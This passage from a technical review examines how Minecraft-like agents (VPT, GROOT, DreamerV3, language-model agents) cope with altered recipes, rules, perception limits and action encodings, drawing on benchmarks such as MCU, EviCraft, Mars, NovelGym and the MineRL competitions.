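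We would expect an agent with a goal to go and check, but this goal came from the instruction. Gemini also presumably knew Minecraft's rules already, so the test shows that SIMA 2 can apply familiar knowledge through unfamiliar pictures and controls. These tests didn't include altered recipes, which would make that knowledge wrong.

### Where benchmarks put the agent

Benchmark designers have to decide where each attempt begins, and a purely random start can make a short task practically impossible. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which introduced the DECKARD agent, many randomly generated worlds started the agent far from the items it needed, stranded on an island, or underwater.

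Many test designers start the agent in a place that suits the task. Cai and colleagues tested GROOT on 30 tasks of their own, each with a fixed starting scene. Of the 20 tasks in collecting, exploring, crafting and tool use, 13 start in plains. The wood-collecting task starts in a forest with an iron axe in hand, and the seagrass task starts by the sea. In a diamond-mining test, GROOT started on plains with a diamond pickaxe and an effect that let it see in the dark. It found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16%), and STEVE-1 found none.

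Cai and colleagues instructed GROOT with clips from a different biome than the one it had to act in, so it had to copy the activity without copying the scenery. They report no comparison with clips from the same biome, so we can't tell how much the change reduced GROOT's performance.

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,452 short tasks and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the starting conditions for each, including the biome, weather, nearby creatures and the player's items. One attempt at mining stone might start with a wooden pickaxe, and another in a rainstorm. GPT-4o then checks that the scene contains everything the task requires. In a sample set-up for mining iron, the commands give the player a stone pickaxe and place iron ore a few blocks away.

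This check makes the scores fairer, but it also removes most of what makes a biome matter. An agent that starts in a desert with iron ore beside it can do exactly what it would do in a forest, so MCU mostly varies the scenery and distractions.

Zheng and colleagues tested GROOT on simple and hard versions of six tasks, with ten attempts each. GPT-4o rated progress from video frames on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of human experts. GROOT's average progress fell from 0.50 on the simple versions to 0.36 on the hard ones. The largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.50, came in a task that required only finding a bed and clicking on it. In the simple version, the bed stood in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, the agent and the bed were inside a house, and the agent sometimes clicked on something else in the room or walked out of the door.

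Progress on fighting skeletons fell from 0.56 to 0.30, the second-largest drop of the six tasks, although Zheng and colleagues list it among the tasks that held up well. With ten attempts per version, chance can greatly affect the result for any single task, so the average is more reliable.

Another of their experiments shows how much variety an agent may need in training. They used reinforcement learning to train policies to hunt sheep, giving each policy between 100 and 10 million starting states. The states differed in biome, equipment, nearby creatures, and the number and distance of the sheep. They then tested every policy across the full range of states. Policies trained on few states did very well on those states and badly on others. This gap shrank as the number of training states grew, and closed at about 10 million.

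Even after all that practice, the agent didn't learn to turn round and look when the sheep started behind it, and it often wandered off towards other objects. This may be a gap in skill rather than a sign that the agent didn't want the sheep. Exploration is hard to learn by trial and error, because turning round brings no reward until a sheep comes into view.

Few results compare an agent's performance in one biome with its performance in another. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023) trained an agent only on recordings from plains and tested it in a flat landscape, where it had to fight sheep, cows and pigs. The flat landscape also had wolves and mushroom cows, which the agent had not met in training and had to leave alone. Its success rates were comparable to those of an agent trained in the flat landscape. This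 is good evidence that the agent could tell its targets from unfamiliar animals, but it had to follow the same plan in both landscapes, which was to find the animal and hit it.

Neither MCU nor SIMA 2 breaks down its scores by biome, so it is hard to tell how much worse a given agent does in a desert or on an ocean shore than on plains. An average over many biomes could hide a complete failure in one of them.

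### Field of view and the size of the menus

Players can also change how the game looks without altering the world itself, by adjusting the field of view, the brightness and the scale of the menus. MCU fixes the picture at 640 by 360 pixels but leaves the other settings adjustable, as they are for human players.

These settings could matter a lot to VPT, which shrinks a 640 by 360 picture to 128 by 128 pixels. A 16 by 16 pixel item icon would end up about 3 pixels wide and 6 high, or about 6 by 11 at twice the menu scale. The larger icon is easier to read, but the distance between two crafting slots also doubles, so a mouse movement that used to land on the right square would fall short.

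If the display settings change, a policy that watches the cursor might correct itself, but one that had learned a fixed movement would probably drop planks in the wrong place and appear unable to craft. It is unclear whether anyone has measured this drop in performance for VPT. Anyone who tests VPT with a changed recipe should first confirm that it still crafts normally under the experiment's display settings.

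### Agents that can't see through rock

Many language-model agents never have to search for anything. When Voyager or ADAM calls a function to mine diamond ore, the function reads the part of the world that the game has loaded around the player and picks a matching block, even one behind solid rock. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *EviCraft* and measured how much it had helped.

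A modified version of the game controls what an agent and its functions can know. Under the strict rule, the agent knows about a block only if it has touched the block or had it in its line of sight. Under the loose rule, the agent knows everything in the loaded area, as it does with the usual tools. Even under the strict rule, the agent sees in every direction at once, up to 64 blocks away and in total darkness, and it never mistakes one block for another.

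Each agent started with nothing and had an hour of game time, which was paused while the language model was running. Yi and colleagues ran every combination of model and rule 50 times, across ten worlds. Three mid-sized models from 2026 reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs under the strict rule and in 76% to 94% under the loose one. The results for one of these models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, show why the rates differ.

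| What the agent may know | Runs that reach a diamond |
|---|---|
| Only what it has seen or touched | 32% |
| The same, but with a 110-degree view | 10% |
| The same, with twice the time | 46% |
| The same, but able to see through rock | 86% |
| The model knows only what it has seen, but its functions know the loaded area | 80% |
| Everything in the loaded area | 90% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from seeing through rock, and most of the lost performance returns when only the functions can do so. A planner that appears to work from what it sees may therefore rely on a function that has access to much more information. This affects how we interpret ADAM's results with altered recipes, because ADAM had to discover that a recipe had changed, but its tools could find the ingredients.

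A stronger model also needed the extra knowledge. Under the strict rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a diamond in 72% of runs but obsidian in only 12%, compared with 82% for obsidian under the loose rule.

Yi and colleagues then ran the stages separately, giving the DeepSeek agent whatever it needed to begin each one. In stages that required no searching, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under the strict rule and 149 of 150 under the loose one. In stages where it had to find iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the End portal, it succeeded in 41 of 150 under the strict rule and 125 of 150 under the loose one. People with the same functions and the same information as the agent under the strict rule completed the diamond stage in 22 of 30 attempts, while the agent completed it in 11. Since people could find diamonds with that information, much of the agent's difficulty was in deciding where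 to look.

Unlike most tests of appearance and scenery, the strict rule changes the best plan, because an agent that can't look up the nearest diamond has to dig for one. In a separate task that rewarded collecting many kinds of item, agents dug blindly between 2 and 23 times as often under the strict rule as under the loose one. They seemed to have found a new way to reach the same goal, but as with XENON, the people who built the system had written much of that flexibility into it. Yi and colleagues had supplied a library of skills that gave the depths at which each ore occurs and recommended a digging pattern for diamonds.

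EviCraft doesn't test policies that act from pixels. VPT is one of these policies and has always had to search using only the view in front of it, so the 10% row is the nearest comparison, though not a close one.

### Does VPT always look for trees?

Cai and colleagues report that wherever they put the version of VPT trained to get diamonds, it first looked for trees and prepared to mine diamonds. It had also lost most abilities not needed to get a diamond. MCU's scores are mostly consistent with this. This version had a progress score of 0.90 for making a crafting table from scratch, while the best of the other three agents tested had 0.45.

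The agent did surprisingly badly at finding a forest, scoring 0.55 against 0.87 for the version that had only imitated people, perhaps because it stopped at the first tree and began to chop.

Looking for trees is the right plan nearly everywhere, because a player who starts with nothing needs wood, whether the goal is a diamond or a wooden pickaxe. An agent that always looks for trees may therefore be planning well or following a habit, and we can tell which only where something better than a tree is within reach.

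Starting an agent in a desert far from trees can show whether it is working towards a diamond or running on habit. A sprinting player covers about 5.6 blocks a second, so a tree 200 blocks away takes about 36 seconds, or 710 ticks, to reach. With VPT's discount of 0.999 per tick, the walk cuts the value of every later reward roughly in half (0.999<sup>710</sup> ≈ 0.49). If there is a village with a smithy only 20 blocks away, the smithy's chest may hold iron ingots or even an iron pickaxe, which would let a player skip most of the early steps. An agent working towards a diamond should look in the chest, while one running on habit should set off across the desert for a tree.

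One of Cai and colleagues' tasks begins almost like this, in front of a villager's house with a treasure chest inside. But that task rewards the agent just for opening the chest, and VPT can't take instructions, so running past the house would not show that VPT is bad at finding diamonds.

Even if VPT did open the chest, it might only be copying people. Players often loot villages, and 70,000 hours of online video must include many examples. A chest alone on open sand would be much rarer in those videos. If an agent took an iron pickaxe from it and went straight underground, without stopping for wood, that would be harder to explain as imitation.

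## What happens when physics, survival rules or resource yields change?

If stone has a new texture, an agent can keep its old plan once it recognises the stone. If stone now yields diamonds and trees no longer give wood, the old plan fails however well the agent recognises objects, and an agent trying to make a pickaxe has to find another way. As with a changed recipe, an agent pursuing a goal should then behave differently from one repeating a habit. Researchers have made such changes mostly in Crafter and in games about crafting a pogo stick, and a few of the results come from policies with fixed weights.

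### A world where stone yields diamonds

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters Crafter in three ways. Terrain changes affect where each material lies, whether the agent can walk on it, and whether walking on it heals, hurts or kills. Changes to survival rules affect creatures and drinks, so cows may shoot arrows and zombies may be good to eat. Changes to task dependencies affect what each block yields, which tool the agent needs to mine it, and what the agent needs to make a table or furnace. Tools are still made from their usual materials, so Mars has no equivalent of the dirt pickaxe.

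One of the test worlds changes only the task dependencies. With bare hands, an agent can get wood from grass, diamonds from stone and coal from diamond blocks. It needs two diamonds to build a table. With a wooden pickaxe, it can get iron from coal blocks. Stone comes only from trees, which only an iron pickaxe can cut, so the agent has to make an iron pickaxe before a stone one, the reverse of the usual order. An agent that followed the steps from ordinary Crafter would stall very early, because it would try to build its table out of wood.

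Random changes can easily make a world impossible to complete. If wood requires a wooden pickaxe and the pickaxe requires wood, the agent cannot start. Tang and colleagues' software therefore builds a tree of requirements for each achievement and searches it for a route that starts from nothing. It also checks that the agent can reach every material on foot. An agent that needs stone to mine diamonds would be stuck if diamonds surrounded the stone. Finally, the software simulates a run through the technology tree to confirm that the world holds enough of each material, since a mined block may turn into something else.

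The designers also kept resources in balance, so if cows now reduce health, something else has to restore it. After five episodes of practice, skilled Crafter players earned rewards of 16 to 18 out of a possible 22 in the seven test worlds.

### Agents trained afresh, and GPT-4

The seven worlds cover each kind of change alone, each pair of changes, and all three together. An agent earns 1 point per achievement, and its score rises or falls by 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. Health starts at 9, so an agent that dies without achieving anything scores −0.9.

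Tang and colleagues trained new agents in each world for a million steps, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and DreamerV3, and then tested each agent in 20 episodes. They also tested agents built on a GPT-4 model from early 2024, without updating its weights. These agents received a text description of the screen and a prompt warning that some mechanics differed from Minecraft. The table gives the average reward.

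| What changed | PPO, retrained | DreamerV3, retrained | GPT-4 with ReAct | GPT-4 with stored plans | GPT-4 with stored plans and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | −0.1 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Survival rules | −0.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Task dependencies | 2.1 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Terrain, survival | 0.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
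| Terrain, dependencies | −0.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Survival, dependencies | −0.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

PPO barely learned ordinary Crafter, so we can learn very little from its failures in the altered worlds. DreamerV3 did best of the agents in five of the seven altered worlds, but its rewards were about half the human players'. It had a million steps in each world, while the humans had five episodes.

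The two GPT-4 agents in the last columns also had five episodes to learn in. Both save plans that worked. After each subgoal, the second also writes down a rule that might explain what happened, and it consults these rules when it plans. The rules helped most when only the task dependencies changed, raising the reward from 1.5 to 5.6. With all three changes, neither agent made any progress.

An agent that saves successful plans can credit the wrong action for a success. In one case, GPT-4 planned to collect wood from a tree, mined grass by accident, and got wood because grass yields wood in that world. The library records only that a plan succeeded, not which action worked, so it saved the plan to mine a tree.

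Giving an agent the rules didn't solve the problem either. When Tang and colleagues put the full rules of the survival-and-dependencies world in the ReAct agent's prompt, its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, still below the 7.9 it earned in ordinary Crafter with that game's rules in the prompt. One GPT-4 agent worked out that a table required two diamonds, but when it revised its plan, it went to collect more wood for it. Another kept looking for a tree when it could have mined nearby stone by hand.

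These agents had a goal in their prompt and could state the new rule, but they still went back to the old methods. Telling the ReAct agent the rules of ordinary Crafter made this worse, and its reward in the world with altered dependencies fell from 5.0 to 1.8.

### DreamerV3 with its weights fixed

Tang and colleagues also tested the DreamerV3 agent they had trained in ordinary Crafter in the altered worlds, without further training. This is the closest published test to running a frozen Minecraft policy under changed rules. The table compares this agent with the agents trained in each world. The score is Stanić and colleagues' measure, which gives extra weight to rare achievements.

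| What changed | Frozen: reward | Retrained: reward | Frozen: score | Retrained: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Terrain | 5.3 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Survival rules | 6.4 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| Task dependencies | 3.0 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 12.1 |
| Terrain, survival | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Terrain, dependencies | 3.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Survival, dependencies | 2.2 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
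| All three | 1.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

Across the seven altered worlds, the frozen agent's average reward was 3.6, compared with 7.9 for the retrained agents. The gap was smallest when only the survival rules changed. Relative to the retrained agents' reward, it was largest when the survival rules and task dependencies changed together.

The frozen agent lost more than half of its reward in the terrain world, which keeps every rule of Crafter and only moves things around, placing coal near grass and iron near sand. That loss is at least as large as the one under new survival rules, so unfamiliar surroundings may also explain much of the drop in the other worlds.

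The frozen agent got a reward of 3.0 in the world with altered dependencies. Drinking, waking up after sleep, and killing cows and zombies don't depend on the technology tree, so an agent could still do all four as it did in Crafter. If it then died, its reward would be 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, close to the frozen agent's result. The frozen agent probably never built a table, although Tang and colleagues don't break its reward down by achievement.

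The agent's failure under Crafter's changed rules shows quite clearly that its policy is brittle, but it doesn't show why, and it is only weak evidence that the agent lacks a goal. An agent acting from habit would fail this way, but so might one that has the goal of making a pickaxe and can't find out how. Crafter has no recipe book, and the agent had trained under only one set of rules, so it had no practice at discovering new ones. It also had good reason to have stopped trying to mine stone by hand, because that does nothing in ordinary Crafter.

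In the world with all three changes, water kills an agent that walks into it, whereas in Crafter it only blocks the way. An agent that walks up to a lake to drink, as it did in Crafter, may die before it can learn from the mistake.

The retrained agents are an imperfect baseline, because altered rules can also make the game easier. When survival rules and dependencies changed, the retrained DreamerV3 scored 15.9, higher than in ordinary Crafter. In the altered world, a tree yields a diamond half of the time, even to an agent with no tools. A frozen agent could collect diamonds there by chopping trees as it learned to do in the ordinary game, so reward alone can't show that an agent has adapted.

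### When cows stop being food

The survival world comes closest to the outcome devaluation test from psychology, which is otherwise hard to run on a frozen policy. Cows shoot arrows and can't be eaten, while zombies are harmless and restore food and health when eaten. A hungry agent that seeks food should leave the cows alone and hunt zombies, while one that has learned to attack cows whenever its food runs low should keep attacking them. Crafter displays the food level on the screen, so the agent can see that killing a cow hasn't raised it.

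Total reward can't distinguish these two agents, because killing a cow still counts as an achievement. The useful measure would be what the agent attacks when it is hungry, and whether that changes after the first few cows it kills provide no food. Tang and colleagues report only total rewards, 6.4 for the frozen agent and 8.6 for the retrained one.

### Later agents on Mars

More recent work on Mars has focused on agents that adapt without retraining. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has a language model predict whether each action will succeed, then compares its predictions with what happens. The model writes rules from its past experience, for example that crafting fails unless a table is nearby, and turns them into short programs. The system keeps a small set of rules that together correct as many wrong predictions as possible. It drops rules that only repeat what the model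 already predicts correctly, so the remaining rules mostly describe how the altered world differs from what the model expects.

Before it acts, the agent checks its plan against these programs and revises the plan if one of them predicts failure. Zhou and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on Mars by 16.1% to 51.6% in success rate and by at least 61.7% in score. As with XENON, people designed the procedure for detecting and correcting mistakes.

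*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a shared set of records from earlier exploration of each world. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off, extracts general conditions from the records and proposes actions, and a separate program blocks any action that violates a condition. This agent had the highest average reward and score over the seven altered worlds, but it still struggled when several kinds of change were combined.

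OntoAct scored about 50% higher than the next-best agent, a ReAct agent that looked up relevant records. The ReAct agent also beat the agents that had learned explicit rules, including a version of WALL-E. One of those agents, NeSyC, had learned conditions so restrictive that they blocked its plans, and it kept waiting instead of acting.

Luna's results may understate what current models can do. In a separate test on repairing simulated factories, turning on reasoning raised OntoAct's success rate from 83% to 97%.

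### Making a pogo stick

Polycraft World is a modified version of Minecraft that researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas first built to teach materials science. In *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*, Goss, Steininger and colleagues (2023) describe how they turned it into a test bed for AI agents. In its main task, the agent has to make a pogo stick, which takes about 60 actions. The agent chops trees, makes planks and sticks, and crafts a tree tap at the crafting table. It then puts the tap against a standing tree, collects rubber, and returns to the table to make the pogo stick.

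Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *NovelCraft* that if some trees stopped giving rubber, an agent would have to change several steps of its plan, using those trees for wood and saving the tap for others. This change is a good test of goal pursuit because the agent still needs rubber and can still get it. But an agent that taps a tree without rubber and then tries the next one might be pursuing rubber or just repeating a step. Telling these apart would require checking whether it stops tapping that kind of tree and starts chopping it for wood.

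Agents in Polycraft usually get far more information than a player would. One command returns the position and name of every object in the arena, another lists the available recipes, and another teleports the agent to a chosen block. Goss and colleagues built a planner that solves the pogo-stick task without any training. It uses a human-written description of the game's rules to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The planner still works if the trees and table move. If a recipe changed, it could keep trying the old one despite having an explicit goal, and somebody would presumably have to rewrite the description.

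### How quickly agents recover

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) moves a similar task to a two-dimensional grid and measures how agents recover from changes. The agent starts with some tools and must complete 13 steps, including trading platinum for titanium and crafting the pogo stick. It receives its inventory and the distance to the nearest object of each type in eight directions, rather than a picture.

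Goel and colleagues compared a hybrid agent with a pure learner. The hybrid agent plans with written rules until an action fails, then uses reinforcement learning to reach any state from which its plan can continue. The pure learner trained on the normal task for 4 million steps and kept training from the same weights after the change. Both agents succeeded in every episode before the change.

The table gives the agents' success rate after each change, before any further training, and the number of steps they needed to recover. All figures are averages over ten runs.

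| Change | Hybrid: success at once | Learner: success at once | Hybrid: steps to recover | Learner: steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 31% | 0% | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Trading works only from one cell away | 50% | 6% | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the trees | 59% | 0% | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 0% | 0% | 252,000 | 127,200 |

The learner's immediate success rate also measures a frozen policy under changed rules, and it is worse than DreamerV3's result on Mars. This is partly because success here means finishing the whole task, while Mars rewards each step. The agent also faced objects and actions it had never encountered. To put out the fire, it had to fetch a bucket of water, though its training had never involved a bucket. The trading change involved no new objects and only required the agent to stand slightly further away, but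 it still reduced success to 6%.

With further training, both agents got back to a success rate of at least 92%. The learner needed far fewer steps than the 4 million it took to learn the original task, so its earlier training helped.

In Goel and colleagues' own figures, the basic learner recovered from the burning table in about half as many steps as the hybrid, although they write that the hybrid agents recovered faster than the learners from every change. When fences blocked the trees, the hybrid was more than ten times as fast, probably because it only had to learn how to get past the fences and could then follow the rest of its plan as before.

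A fifth change added a chest that held everything the agent needed for the pogo stick. The hybrid agent carried on with the long route, because it reconsiders its plan only when an action fails and the chest doesn't make anything fail. It ignored a large shortcut even though its designers had given it an explicit goal, so if VPT ran past a chest of iron tools, that would be weaker evidence of habit than it seems.

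### Noticing a change and coping with it

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to develop AI systems that cope with situations their designers didn't anticipate. Some teams created novelties, and others built agents that had to detect, describe and cope with them. Goss and colleagues' pogo-stick task was one of the programme's tests. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

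*NovelCraft* tests whether a system can notice new objects and sort them into categories, but not whether it can cope with them. Feeney and colleagues recorded an agent making pogo sticks, sometimes with an unfamiliar object in the world. Of their 53 novelties, 51 were objects, such as jukeboxes, that had no effect on the task. The other two were fences around trees and a new kind of tree that the agent could harvest more efficiently.

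The agent used the game's list of objects and ignored the images, which other systems then searched for novelties. Even in altered episodes, only about one image in six showed enough of a new object to count. Combining images with the list of objects helped systems notice novelties sooner. But an agent whose task is to get a pogo stick has no reason to react to a jukebox, so whether it detects or ignores one doesn't show whether it is pursuing a goal or following a habit.

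Independent evaluators in SAIL-ON measured both novelty detection and performance, but the available results are from the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, and that the evaluators introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest. The agent won 76% of games without a novelty.

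With one of the hardest kinds of novelty, the agent noticed the change in 48% of trials and won only 29% of games, little better than the 25% expected for each of four equal players. With another hard kind, it noticed the change in only 32% of trials but won 82% of games. Noticing a change and coping with it are evidently quite different abilities, and some novelties don't require the agent to adapt. A Minecraft agent could likewise notice a changed recipe and still fail, or succeed without noticing it.

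### From grids to Minecraft

Frozen policies would probably fail in Minecraft as they did in these games, but not to the same degree. Mars changes many rules at once, while an experimenter in Minecraft could change a single recipe. The retrained and frozen DreamerV3 agents also had simpler controls. In Crafter, an agent can test in one action whether it can collect stone with bare hands, while VPT would need many ticks and could soon forget the result. However, Minecraft has a recipe book that can show a frozen policy the new rule, whereas a policy in Crafter has to discover it by chance.

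The agents with symbolic inputs can't confuse dirt with planks, because the game gives them each object's name. Their failures are easier to interpret than VPT's would be, since misperception can't explain them. For the same reason, their successes are weak evidence about a policy that has to recognize objects from blurred icons.

Goss and colleagues trained one Polycraft agent from screenshots to carry an object from one room to another. It succeeded about 94% of the time in mazes it had not trained on, which had different passages and colours but the same rules. The agents in this work that met new rules didn't learn from screenshots.

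The results with language models may transfer better to Minecraft. GPT-4 answered 81% of 72 questions about Crafter's ordinary rules correctly, so it started Mars with strong expectations, which it often followed even when they contradicted what it had just seen. Language models' training data contains far more about Minecraft than about Crafter, so they should be at least as prone to this mistake when Minecraft's rules change.

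## What happens when actions do something else or take a different time?

An experimenter can change what the agent's outputs do without changing the rest of the world. If the key for "forward" moves the character back, trees still give wood and a wooden pickaxe still takes planks, but nearly every step of a familiar plan goes wrong. In Daw and colleagues' formula, a new recipe changes T only where the agent crafts, while remapped keys change it everywhere. Timing can change too. If logs become harder to break, an agent that holds the attack button only as long as it used to will get no wood.

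### The MineRL finals

The best-documented changes to Minecraft's actions come from the MineRL competitions of 2019 and 2020, where the goal was to build an agent that could find a diamond. Teams submitted trained agents in Round 1 but only code in Round 2, and the organisers used that code to train new agents from scratch in an altered game. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2019 finalists' code was run with unfamiliar textures and an altered set of actions. Guss and colleagues write that the organisers also changed the game's dynamics, but they don't say how, so we can't tell whether any block became harder to break.

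According to Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021) in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, the altered actions of 2019 still had meaningful labels. Teams could combine these actions by hand into longer ones, which the rules allowed as long as the choice didn't depend on the state of the game. For 2020, the organisers removed the labels and encoded every action as 64 numbers.

They did this with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder g turns data into a code and a decoder f turns the code back. The encoder took an action, such as attacking while turning five degrees left, and produced 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The agent had to output 64 numbers of its own, which the decoder turned into an action in the game. The organisers trained the pair to minimise

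L = E[d(f(g(y)), y) + Hinge(g(y), Z)] + E[Hinge(f(z), X)]

Here y is a random action, z is a random code, X is the set of allowed actions and Z is the set of allowed codes. The term d measures how much the rebuilt action differs from the original. Each hinge term is zero inside the allowed set and grows with the distance outside it. Minimising L therefore makes the code reversible and ensures that nearly any 64 numbers the agent outputs decode to a valid action. The organisers trained the networks until the error was at most 10<sup>−12</sup>. They encoded the inventory in the same way but left the picture unchanged.

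Many different codes would meet these conditions, and the organisers switched to a new one for Round 2. A policy trained in Round 1 might have learned that a certain list of 64 numbers crafts planks. In Round 2 the same list would have produced an unrelated mixture of keys, and nothing on the screen would have explained why. A person using a keyboard scrambled this thoroughly would also be stuck for a long time. The Round 1 agents would therefore almost certainly have failed in the new game, whatever goals they were pursuing.

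Most leading teams dealt with the code by sorting the recorded human actions into groups and letting the agent choose among typical examples. NoActionWasted used 150 groups because fewer left out rare but important actions.

### Why the scores don't measure a trained agent's robustness

The score is the average reward over 200 episodes, on a scale from 1 point for a log to 1,024 for a diamond.

| Team (2020) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Known change between rounds |
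|---|---|---|---|
| cit-ec.de | 6.40 | 72.51 | Switched from learning only from human recordings to practising in the game as well |
| HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 | Added components for stone tools and for finding iron |
| michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 | None reported |
| NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 | None reported |

No Round 1 agent played in Round 2, so the table doesn't show that three of the four agents survived the changes or benefited from them. The organisers trained new agents in the altered game and altered the human recordings to match, so the code could learn from people who appeared to be playing under the new conditions. Teams could also revise their code during Round 2. They received a score after each submission, and only the best one counted.

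HelloWorld's results show how much such revisions matter. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's system, which gives each stage of the task its own small agent and trains a scheduler to choose between them. In Round 1 the agents chopped trees, made a wooden pickaxe and dug stone. These stages earn 35 points in total, so the system could hardly score more than that in an episode. For Round 2 the team added one agent to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace and another to search for iron ore.

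Mao and colleagues list how far the final system got in each episode. In 61 of the 200 episodes it reached the furnace or iron ore, and these episodes supplied nearly 90% of its points. If we cap each episode at 35 points, so that only the stages the Round 1 system was built for count, the Round 2 average falls from 39.55 to about 15, below the Round 1 score of 19.84. The retrained system may therefore have been slightly worse at the early stages in the altered game. The comparison is rough because the worlds were different and the team may have changed other parts of its code.

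(Mao and colleagues' table of Round 2 scores omits cit-ec.de and puts HelloWorld first, whereas the organisers put cit-ec.de first. They don't explain the difference.)

Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) argue in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* that retraining on new textures "guarantees" that submissions are "robust to perturbations". The claim is fair if a submission is a learning procedure, which the organisers wanted to judge, but it doesn't apply to a trained policy.

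### Did hand-written tricks fail in 2019?

Guss and colleagues write that entrants in 2019 used small, hand-shaped subpolicies, which "were not robust to domain shifts" because they depended on what the game's actions and items meant. For example, *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) replaced the learned policies for crafting with fixed sequences of actions, which would fail if the effects of those actions changed.

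The organisers don't report a test that isolates these subpolicies, and the 2019 scores provide only mixed support for the remark. Six teams appear in the published tables for both rounds. Three improved, including the winner, CDS, which went from 29.62 to 61.61, and three got worse, including CraftRL, which fell from 33.15 to 23.81. The average for the six rose from about 25 to 34. If the tricks had failed in the altered game, we would expect a larger drop, since every leading team had simplified the actions by hand or otherwise. The three highest scorers of Round 1 are missing from the Round 2 table, and Milani and colleagues don't say why. Those teams may have broken a rule, in which case their absence would not be evidence about robustness.

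The results could also mean that the tricks worked fairly well in 2019 because the changes were mild, and that the organisers hid the actions in 2020 to stop teams from relying on the tricks. The average Round 2 score of the top nine teams fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020, but the 2020 entrants also had four days of training instead of six, and many were different teams.

### Holding the button for long enough

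A block takes damage for as long as the player keeps attacking it, and recovers as soon as the player stops. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which uses a language model to write rewards for Minecraft agents, gives 60 attacks in a row as the usual number needed to break a block. An agent or designer that treats this number as fixed will be wrong once blocks become harder.

Suppose an experimenter doubles the hardness of logs, so that breaking one by hand takes 120 ticks instead of 60. An agent that has learned to attack for 60 ticks and then walk forward to collect the log will stop when the log is half broken. Its progress resets each time it stops, so it could spend the whole episode at the tree without getting any wood. An agent that keeps attacking while there is a trunk in front of it will get the log after 120 ticks. If the experimenter halves the hardness instead, both agents get the wood,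 but the first wastes 30 ticks hitting the air or the next block.

Passing this test is weak evidence of a goal, because attacking whenever a trunk is in view can be a habit. VPT is probably closer to the second agent. It punched the villager under the leaves for around ten seconds, far longer than a log normally takes, so it would probably still break a log of twice the hardness. A log of three times the hardness would take 180 ticks, which is longer than VPT's memory, so by the time the log broke, the agent would have forgotten everything from before it began to chop.

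Harder blocks are also difficult to break for a policy that samples each action from a probability distribution, because a single tick without attacking loses all progress on the block. If the policy attacks with probability p at each tick, independently of the other ticks, getting n attacks in a row takes (1 − p<sup>n</sup>) / ((1 − p) × p<sup>n</sup>) ticks on average.

| Probability of attacking at each tick | Block needs 6 ticks | Block needs 60 ticks | Block needs 120 ticks |
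|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 6 ticks | 60 ticks | 121 ticks |
| 99% | 6 ticks | 83 ticks | 234 ticks |
| 90% | 9 ticks | about 5,600 ticks (nearly 5 minutes) | about 3.1 million ticks (43 hours) |

A policy that is nearly certain to attack is barely affected by the change in hardness, apart from the extra time. One that attacks 90% of the time does well with quick blocks but almost never breaks a log at normal speed, even though it behaves exactly the same way in front of the tree in both cases.

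### Agents trained with different timings

For this reason, faster block breaking makes training much easier, and a policy trained with it would not have needed to become nearly certain of its actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which samples its actions at random and earns a small bonus in training for keeping them varied. This bonus works against holding one button for 60 ticks. Its Minecraft environment apparently broke blocks many times faster than the normal game, in which case the diamonds it collected are evidence about play under altered timing. Running the same weights at normal speed would be an easy test of a frozen policy, but it is unclear whether anyone has done it. The agent might well fail at the first tree, and the table suggests that this could happen solely because its training never required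 it to be nearly certain.

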